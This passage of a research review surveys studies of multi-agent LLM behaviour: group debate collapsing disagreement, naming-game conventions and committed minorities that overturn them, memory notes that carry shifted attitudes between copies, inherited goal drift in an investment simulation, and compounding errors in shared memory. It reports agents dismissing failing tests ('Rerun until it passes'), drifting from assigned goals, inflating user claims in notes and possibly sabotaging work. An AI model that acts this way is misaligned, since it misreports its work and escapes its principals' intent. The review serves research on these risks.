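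Some features of Fadel and colleagues' design may also have affected their result. Thirteen of the 25 copies were told to favour information that supports their beliefs, and the researchers did not run the discussion without this instruction. The scoring model matched a human annotator's label exactly on 62% of a sample of statements, and was usually too extreme when it was wrong. But in 98 of 108 runs, the copies' own stance labels also showed a greater loss in groups, so the scorer did not create the main effect.

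### Prompts that slow the loss

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of preserving disagreement without changing the model:

- **Private Anchor** has each copy write a private answer before its public one. The public prompt tells it to lean on its own view, more strongly when several neighbours have just moved in the same direction to follow the group.
- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** hides names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back recent arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each copy answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changes its stance only if both answers move it the same way. A copy whose stance has not changed for two rounds also reads an argument for the opposite side.
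- **Role-Grounding Reasoning** has each copy write a sentence about its own role and use it in its argument. The prompt adds that agreement is not a reason.

| Method | Variance after ten rounds | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs that kept more variance than without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.8 | – |
| Private Anchor (public answers) | 0.179 | 3.9 | 65 of 108 |
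| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 4.0 | 84 of 108 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 3.6 | 74 of 108 |

The averages in the third column cover only runs in which the variance halved within ten rounds. That happened in 105 of the 108 ordinary runs and in 84 to 91 runs with each method. In most runs, then, the methods delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

Order-balanced debate worked best. With it, no group reached complete agreement, and only five ended with every view on one side. But the scoring model also determined which changes of stance this method allowed, so its scores are not an independent measure of the improvement. The researchers did not measure the quality of the arguments, so the method might also have made copies less responsive to good ones.

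The groups had incurred 62 to 69% of their total loss by round 2. Fadel and colleagues therefore advise collecting each agent's judgement before it reads the others' judgements. For the ten copies that maintain the online shop, this would mean asking each one what it thinks about the failing payment test before it opens the shared notebook.

### How a shared name forms

The researchers gave the copies in these discussions their starting views. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), copies instead made their own first choices in a naming game. The game has no right answer, so any preference the group develops must come from the copies and their interactions with each other.

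Most runs used 24 copies of one model. The software repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose a name, which was a single letter, from a shuffled list. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see both players' choices and the points from its last five games. The prompt described a game between two players, so no copy knew that it belonged to a group or had any reason to seek agreement across one.

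Most early games fail because there are ten letters to choose from. Copies tend to repeat a letter after a match and switch to their partner's letter after a failure. A letter that gets slightly ahead by chance then appears in more games and more memories, so it produces more matches and gets further ahead. In all four models tested, the whole group eventually used one letter. Three of them did so within 15 rounds of play by the population, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies of Llama 3 70B also settled on one letter.

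### A preference that no single copy shows

If copies treated the letters alike, each letter should win equally often. To test this, the researchers gave copies only two letters, Q and M. Copies with an empty memory chose each about half the time, with no statistically clear preference in any model. The groups were far less even:

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Groups that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
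| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

The result for Claude is weaker than the others, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The researchers traced how the preference arises in Llama 3.1. The first choice is close to even, with 50.8% for M. In its second game, a copy keeps a letter that matched 99.4% of the time and drops one that failed 97.3% of the time, so M and Q remain about equally common. By the third game, the copy reacts differently to equivalent experiences with the two letters:

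| Result of the first two games | Chooses M if its last partner chose M | Chooses Q if its last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If a copy treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. When all eight histories are equally likely, a copy chooses M 56.3% of the time. Copies that failed twice account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%. Other copies then see M more often and match on it more often, until the whole group uses it.

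The preference is therefore already in the weights, but it does not show up in an empty context. Training a model to follow instructions is not the only possible cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training also showed an early preference when the names were two random strings.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on socially loaded word pairs. Being in a group could strengthen or reverse the preference a model showed as a single copy, or create one where it had none. Single copies of Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", single copies of all the models behaved nearly alike, yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

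Larger groups chose more predictably, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, larger groups stay closer to their starting belief because random choices cancel out. Random choices cancel out here too, but a consistent preference remains, so adding copies makes drift toward that preference more certain.

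### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Once a group agrees on a name, every copy remembers only successful games with that name, and in most cases the agreement lasts indefinitely. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firm the agreement was by adding committed agents, which always used the other name. Each time an ordinary copy plays one of these agents, it fails and sees the other name used.

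A simple rule shows why a small number of them may achieve little while a few more change everything. In a large group, suppose an ordinary copy uses the new name whenever at least three of its last five partners did. Let c be the share of committed agents and x the share of ordinary copies that currently use the new name. A random partner then uses it with probability p = c + (1 − c)x, and the share of ordinary copies that use it next is

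x_next = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Under this rule, everyone ends up using the new name if more than about 16.5% of the group is committed. At 15%, x rises from zero to about 6% and stops, while at 20% it keeps rising until everyone uses the new name.

Real copies do not treat the two names alike, so the threshold depends on which name the group already uses:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
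|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. In groups of Llama 2, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group, a majority, to overturn M. The figures for Llama 3 are not fully comparable with the rest, because its copies remembered only three games and each test had three runs instead of ten.

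Later measurements on other models confirm that no single threshold applies to language models. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated thresholds for large groups from models' measured choices in *Indirect tipping*. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a committed 3% of the group could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. When a target was difficult to reach, moving everyone to a third word first sometimes took fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, but this was true of fewer than 10% of such two-step routes.

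Such a change can also outlast the agents that caused it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 copies of Gemma that favoured gender self-identification. The copies switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Removing a source of bad notes may therefore restore one belief but not another.

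Mixing different models in a group adds another source of influence. In naming games across seven model families, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's preferred name took over. Larger models repeated the majority view in their memory more consistently, which gave them more influence over the group. If copies of a new model join copies of an older one, the new model's habits could spread even if nobody has shown that those habits are better.

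### Were the copies repeating what they had read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may have learned the game's outcome before playing it. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one name. Barrie and Törnberg add that after a successful match, the simulation's code limits a copy's options to the matched name, which makes later matches on that name trivial.

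In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that when they asked models who their opponent was, every answer described a single player. If each copy kept its first successful name, a larger group would not reach agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names. The researchers also point out that a committed minority could not overturn an established name if the copies were following a memorised script.

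The reply is convincing on the group preference, because knowing the game might lead copies to repeat a match but gives them no reason to favour M over Q. Barrie and Törnberg's objection matters more for the claim that copies would form conventions in unfamiliar situations, since all of these experiments use much the same game.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), a larger re-run, found another explanation for some of the agreement. It tested 12 small open models with 24 copies and ten names, and ten of the models formed conventions. In five of those ten, the copies made the same choice from the start, matching on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 games, so they had no need to negotiate.

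Bin Tareaf then gave each copy the list in a different order. Those five models now took 75 to 129 games to agree, compared with the 50 that the software had needed to detect agreement before. They still settled on the same name, so the copies shared a preference for the name itself rather than its position in the list. The fixed order had only made agreement faster. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, and their test with two letters ruled out a clear initial preference.

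The re-run also measured how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a group's convention. The test covered nine models whose groups had a convention to overturn. A minority of 20% was enough for two models, and 30% or 40% was enough for five. For the other two, no minority tried, up to 40%, overturned the convention. Experiments with people put the threshold between 21% and 25%.

Small changes in the prompt could determine whether a convention formed. Copies of Phi-3 stopped agreeing when their description of themselves appeared as a table instead of a sentence. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did when given a self-interested persona.

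Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that experiments that write a reward into the prompt cannot reveal what copies would care about without it. In the naming game, copies agree to earn points, but copies that share a notebook usually earn nothing for agreeing. However, De Marzo and colleagues' copies followed majorities without any reward, so copies can conform without points, at least when they can see how many others hold each view.

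### Lost variety and a new preference

The discussions and the naming games changed groups in different ways. Fadel and colleagues showed that contact between copies removed variety. They did not compare the winning side with the view a fresh copy would give, so we cannot tell from their result whether the groups moved towards the model's trained values or away from them. Flint Ashery and colleagues did compare their groups with a fresh copy. With Llama 3.1, a fresh copy chose M 50.8% of the time and every group ended at 100%, a drift of 49 percentage points.

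A copy cannot play the naming game without a partner, so the game has no solo control like the one for the discussions. The nearest substitute is a single copy given a balanced, made-up history. After two of these made-up games, it chose M 56% of the time. Most of the rise to 100% therefore probably came from copies reacting to each other's choices, although a longer balanced history might also have strengthened the preference.

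Tests of single copies can predict a group preference if they cover the contexts that the group will produce. In their study of group size, Flint and colleagues recorded how each model chose given every possible memory of up to five games. With two words, there are 1,365 such memories. Simulations based on these choices closely matched groups of real copies. Nobody could list every context that might arise in a free discussion or a shared notebook, but a developer could test fresh copies on samples of both.

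Some effects of contact do not last. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, agents' texts became more alike when the agents could see each other's output and less alike when they could not, and the effect did not build up over the rounds. A naming convention lasts longer, even though each copy remembers only five games, because every new game puts the same name back into memory.

Replacing the copies one at a time would probably not remove such a convention. A new copy would meet the established name in every game and, if it behaved like Llama 3.1, would almost always switch to it after its first failure. Replacing all the copies at once would leave the group with no convention, unless the new copies inherited a notebook that contained the name.

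## How work and reading change one copy's views, and how its notes pass the change on

A notebook can carry a changed view only if some copy first changes its view and then writes it down, and a single copy can do both without a group. A short stretch of reasoning was enough to make Smolin and Wilder's instances diverge, although answers from one line of reasoning usually still helped predict behaviour after another.

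### Arguing and reading

Geng and colleagues compared a model's answers and actions before and after four activities. In the debates, two models from different companies took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to help with a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or encouraging empathy. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research task, the model searched the web for material on the same topics and took notes.

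The table shows how often the models changed their stated position (before the slash) and their action (after the slash). The persuasion figures are for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
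| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |

Answers and actions both changed, but often by different amounts. After debate, GPT-5 changed its answers more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its answers.

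Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated positions changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

Some of these changes could be noise. A copy that picks one of two positions 80% of the time gives different answers on two independent tries 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if nothing happens in between. The main results include no baseline for this random variation. GPT-5's stated political views changed on only 1.7% of questions after research, so those views must be fairly steady, and the 13.5% change after reading is probably a real effect. Its answers to the moral and safety questions may be less steady. But its ratings on those questions moved an average of 29 points away from its original side on a 100-point scale, which chance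 could produce only if the ratings were very unstable.

Models from different companies often disagree on the questions debated. That may partly explain why GPT-5 changed its position so much more often than the models in Qian's political debates, whose last choice nearly always matched their first.

Reading moved the models' stated views towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had further to move. Longer reading of conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts usually shifted views early or not at all.

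Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text change a model's answers. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, it still changed 90%. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. However, when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77% of its answers, so a few relevant sentences can have nearly as much effect as a whole book. Even so, removing the passages on a topic from a copy's reading would not reliably protect its views on that topic.

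### Preferences that leak into unrelated tasks

Many agents also load stored notes about their user, which are meant to have some influence. An agent that books flights, for example, should know if its user always buys the cheapest ticket. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences also alter unrelated professional tasks. In one of their examples, an agent whose user likes to skim novels chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue.

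The benchmark has 105 such tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each task ran with no notes, with five or six neutral notes about the user's private life, and with the same number of notes that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. If P* is the set of settings that matter for the task, and D is the subset that got worse compared with having no notes, the degradation rate is

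r = |D| / |P*|

An agent that weakens two of four critical settings has a rate of 0.5. Drift is the rate with biased notes minus the rate with neutral notes, which excludes any effect of simply having notes.

All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neutral notes produced drift rates between 0.05 and 0.12, and biased notes produced rates between 0.38 and 0.83. These figures describe a worst case, because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the notes often shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. Nobody has measured how often real users' notes cause this drift.

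The models seem to treat a fact about the user as an instruction. Dabas and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it chose a setting. Biased notes shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to favour, say, speed in every decision. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. Memory software can make this worse, since it often drops the personal context and stores the preference as a general rule.

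Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral notes. A filter that removed irrelevant notes before the model saw them worked perfectly on the benchmark. On harder cases, where judging relevance took some reasoning, the filter kept only 61% of the useful notes and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### Repetitive work and faith in the system

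In both sets of experiments, the text that changed the model came from someone else. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, asked whether a copy's own working conditions can change its views. They told each copy that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarise according to strict rules. They then varied four conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
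|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no explanation of what was wrong |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or higher pay for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful or curt |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be shut down and replaced |

The experiment had 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 115 for each of the 32 combinations. In the harder version of the work, the manager rejected adequate summaries. Afterwards, each copy rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

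Copies that had gone through the repeated rejections expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's tone made no big difference. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution, labour unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models did not.

The average shift was about 2 to 5% of the scale, or 0.12 to 0.30 points if the percentage refers to the six points between 1 and 7. For Claude, this was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. A shift of so few points can be a medium to large effect because copies of one model give such similar answers. If Claude's shift was 0.3 points, the standard deviation of its answers was only about half a point. People's answers would normally vary much more, so the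 same shift would be a small effect in a group of people.

If the scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations means that a random copy from the hard condition has less faith in the system than a random copy from the easy one about 66% of the time. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning 'Marxists'. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) made a stronger claim, that mistreated agents had turned to Marxism and demanded collective bargaining rights. Agents did use words such as "unionize" when Hall and colleagues asked them for posts and opinion pieces, but on the survey a typical shift would lower a copy's score from 4.0 to about 3.8.

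The hard work involved more rounds, more rejections and less explanation than the easy work, and its context was longer as a result, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A third group that went through as many rounds as the hard group but received useful feedback would help separate them. Comparing the original two groups with fresh copies that had done no work would also show whether the hard work lowered faith in the system or the easy work raised it.

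Other evidence suggests that repeated turns alone can affect some models but not others. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) scored the frustration in models' replies as pressure continued over several turns. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached the threshold for high negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Developers therefore cannot assume that different models will react to tedious work in the same way.

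### Notes to a future copy

The changed attitude would normally disappear with the session. Hall and colleagues ran 320 follow-up sessions to see whether notes could pass it on. After the work, each copy wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself. New copies then received these notes and did the easy version of the work. On average, those given notes from the hard condition also showed the shift in attitude, although nobody had unfairly rejected their own work.

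The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. One from Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to "guard your internal state against the frustration of being unheard". A reviewer who searched the notes for political opinions would have approved most of them.

Hall and colleagues call this follow-up preliminary, partly because of its size. If the sessions were split evenly into 80 readers and 80 non-readers, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(2/80), or about 0.16 standard deviations. An inherited shift half as large as Claude's original one would then be barely distinguishable from zero.

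The instruction for the notes probably also made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Copies were told that the reader would be working in a different setting, and were asked for the most important things they had "noticed, learned, or realized". Advice about the summarising task would be of little use to that reader, so the copies had little to write about except the experience itself. A developer who asks for a list of useful commands may get notes that don't reflect the working conditions at all.

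Role-play is another possible explanation, which Hall and colleagues largely accept. The prompts describe a worker, a boss and a pay scheme, so the model may continue the story with the opinions such a worker might hold. But if so, a rude manager and pay decided by a coin flip should also have led the model to play an aggrieved worker, since both are familiar grievances, yet they had little effect.

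Even if the copies were only playing a part, an agent playing one while deciding insurance claims could treat people differently. Role-play would limit the situations in which the shift occurs. The ten copies that maintain the online shop may rerun a failing test for hours, but they have no boss and no pay. If the story about labour caused the shift, their views should hardly change. Researchers could check this by having an automatic program reject the work, with no mention of workers or wages.

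Some of what the copies wrote showed that they knew they were in a study. This knowledge alone would not explain the result, because Hall and colleagues compared two conditions and copies in both could have it. But if the repeated rejections made the study's purpose easier to guess, the copies that received them might have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

The follow-up also covered only one handover. Suppose hard work lowers a copy's faith in the system by s points, and each copy inherits a fraction q of its predecessor's shift by reading its notes. If all later copies do easy work, the shift after g handovers is s·q^g. If every copy also does hard work, the shift approaches s/(1 − q). With s = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the shift is about 0.04 points after three handovers in the first case and approaches 0.6 points in the second. The experiment suggests that q is above zero,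 but one handover can't show whether q stays the same from copy to copy.

The shift is in survey answers, which Geng and colleagues found to be an unreliable guide to how much a copy's actions will change. Hall and colleagues suggest that an agent with less faith in the system might shirk or sabotage its work, and they plan to test this.

### What agents write down on their own

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied notes that agents choose to write without being invited to reflect. They tested two personal-assistant programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with 16 models. In a first chat of five turns, a user makes a doubtful claim. The software then deletes the conversation but keeps any notes, and the agent answers three neutral questions in a new session. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative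 "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preferred method. In the new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue everything they own.

Depending on the model and program, agents saved the claim in 10% to 73% of runs. Mao and colleagues counted a later session as a failure if any of its three answers relied on the claim, and averaged the failure rate over four ways of relying on it. The rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Because the later session had no access to the first chat, the 35.6% shows how often models side with such claims anyway, much as a solo control shows what copies do without contact.

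The gap of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of the notes. Agents choose what to save, and a fresh copy may also accept a claim that seems convincing enough to write down. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was 28.4 points, so differences between tasks explain only a small part of the full gap.

The agent often changed the claim when it wrote the note. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled part of the user's philosophy. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. Answers sided with the claim most often when the note had given it more authority. Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects. When the later questions came from a different field, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

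Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. But the newest models from four companies still failed more often when a claim was saved in their notes, in 40.8% of runs compared with 16.8% without one. For their predecessors, the figures were 75.9% and 47.3%. The ratio between the two rates grew from 1.6 to 2.4, but the gap shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points. The improvement came mainly from newer models being less likely to accept the claim in the first place.

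The choice of program could matter as much as the choice of model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs with Hermes-Agent and 20.7% with OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed about twice as often with OpenClaw as with Hermes-Agent. Testing a model alone would therefore reveal little about how it behaves with a particular memory system.

Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the effect in one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates when the later questions stayed in the same field:

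| Correction after the first chat | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent must treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Correcting the notes helped even though about three quarters of the saved claims were still in them. A strong instruction not to save the claim also helped, cutting the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% across all tasks with Hermes-Agent. The drop in saved claims can't explain the whole improvement, because the failure rate would have fallen only to about 33% if the remaining notes had been as harmful as before. Those notes exaggerated the claim's status less often, which may explain some of the difference. Distrusting all notes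 has a drawback, since most of them are presumably true, and Mao and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how much useful memory survives.

### Inheriting a course of action

The copies in Hall and colleagues' follow-up inherited an attitude. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents also inherit behaviour. An agent manages an investment fund in a simulation. Its instructions tell it to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. It can't do both. If B_s is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_m the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and B the total budget, drift is

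GD = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_s − B_m) / B

An agent with 70% of its money in profitable stocks and 30% in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.3. The measure depends only on current holdings, so an agent can bring its drift back to zero by selling the wrong stocks.

Under the pressure, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal over 30 steps. Seven newer models or versions, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift. Each newer model then took over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with the whole record in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, generally moved the fund even further from its assigned goal. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

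These results come from a single GPT-4o-mini record and varied widely between runs. An inherited record had a quite different effect in a second simulation, where agents decided which emergency patients to see first, so the effect depends heavily on the setting. A full record also gives the next agent much more to imitate than two or three paragraphs of notes do.

Some of what the new agents inherited was the situation their predecessors had left. In another version, the agent had instructions to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most models that took over after the switch invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old low-emission stocks. A copy can make sound decisions from its first step and still leave its predecessor's mistakes in place. In the online shop, a new copy might stop dismissing failed payment tests but never go back to the faulty code its predecessor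 had approved.

One test used the same model before and after its goal changed, which makes it closer to one copy taking over from another. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, in line with the record of their earlier actions. The version of Claude that reasons before responding switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

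How well a model generally obeyed the developer's instructions did not predict whether it would resist another model's drift. When a user message openly contradicted the assigned goal, Qwen3-235B followed the goal more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, but it was among the most likely to drift when given a record of another model's drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from GPT-4o-mini's drift only when its instructions stated that the goal applied to the entire budget, including stocks the fund already held. This clearer wording made little difference for most of the other models.

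## How false lessons build up in a memory that many copies write to

In the fund simulation, an agent inherited a record from a single predecessor. A copy that inherits a lesson from a shared memory also adds to that memory, so it can write an inherited error back for later copies to find. In the online shop, the notebook contains the first copy's note about the payment test, "Rerun until it passes." A second copy retrieves the note, reruns the test instead of investigating, and records another success. A third copy finds two notes that agree, along with two work logs in which rerunning the test succeeded.

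Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The second note no longer depends on the first, so it remains if someone deletes the first. The work logs also remain, and another copy could draw the same lesson from them again.

### A model of the error in memory

Let V(t) be the amount of error in the memory after t updates, g the share of it that each update corrects, and n the new error that each update adds. Then

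V(t+1) = (1 − g) V(t) + n

The error stops changing when each update removes as much as it adds, so gV = n and V = n/g. With g = 0.1 and n = 0.02, it settles at 0.2. These are the values for a memory that starts without errors:

| Correction g | New error n | After 10 updates | After 50 updates | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
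| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

Halving the new error halves the final level, and halving the correction doubles it. If nothing corrects the memory, every update adds another 0.02 and the error grows without limit, unless it is measured on a scale where 1 means that everything is wrong, in which case it stops at 1.

The starting point does not affect the final level. A memory that starts at 0.8 also ends at 0.2, so a single bad note does no permanent damage as long as correction continues. For the same reason, a single clean-up does not help for long. With the values in the first row, a cleaned memory is back up to 0.13 after ten updates.

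The effect of adding copies depends on who corrects the notes. Suppose each step is a day and the number of copies doubles, so n rises from 0.02 to 0.04. If the copies also correct each other's notes twice as often, g doubles too and the error still settles at 0.2. If one engineer makes all the corrections and can't work any faster, g stays the same and the error settles at 0.4.

So far n has been constant, but in the loop described above, wrong notes lead to more wrong notes. Suppose each update adds n₀ + aV, where a measures how strongly existing errors produce new ones. The error then settles at n₀/(g − a) if a is less than g. With g = 0.1, n₀ = 0.02 and a = 0.05, it settles at 0.4, compared with 0.2 when a = 0. If a is at least as large as g, the error grows without limit even though copies keep correcting the memory.

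In *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the error in this kind of memory on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if copies save every lesson they write, and each update removes on average at least a share g of the error and adds at most n, the expected error ends up no higher than n/g. To show that the error also stays above zero, they need a second condition, that each update removes no more than a fixed share of the error and adds at least a fixed amount, however good the memory already is. Saving every lesson does not guarantee this, because copies might write fewer bad lessons as the memory improves, and the error could then fall to zero. Researchers can check which case applies by plotting the error after each update against the error before it. If each update removes exactly a share g of the error and adds exactly n, the points lie on a line with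 slope 1 − g that meets the vertical axis at n.

### Copies repeat what they retrieve

Errors multiply only if copies imitate the mistakes they read. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on networked devices. Before each task, the agent retrieved the most similar tasks from its memory, along with its earlier answers to them. The more similar a new task was to a stored one, the more similar the new answer was to the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong.

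The rule for saving answers therefore had a large effect on success rates:

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved everything did worse than agents that learned nothing. To see how much of this came from stored mistakes, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records with the correct answers filled in. The gap between this version and the ordinary one widened over time when the agent saved everything, as expected from the loop, and also when a language model chose what to save. The gap closed when only answers close to the known solution entered memory. Few deployed agents have a known solution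 to compare with, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what is achievable in practice.

Mistaken notes can make an agent perform worse even after a lot of experience. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a game world and wrote notes on what they learned, and some performed worse after 30 hours than at the start. One had noted that it should build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. This was false, and an identical copy without that belief in its notes built taller towers.

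### When the other agents remember it wrong

A copy may also read a false claim in a discussion and then save it. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions under five protocols. The model answered alone in the first protocol. In the other four, it first read messages from other agents that all argued for the same wrong answer.

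The other agents either had no particular roles or played five scripted ones: one introduced the error, one invented supporting details, one claimed everyone agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts and then gave in. In the short-term protocols, the model answered right after the discussion. In the long-term protocols, a summary of its conclusions replaced the discussion, and the model answered from that summary in a new conversation.

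| Protocol | Average error rate, 13 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 28% | 18% |
| Agents without roles, short term | 58% | 36% |
| Agents without roles, long term | 49% | 14% |
| Agents with roles, short term | 65% | 42% |
| Agents with roles, long term | 57% | 39% |

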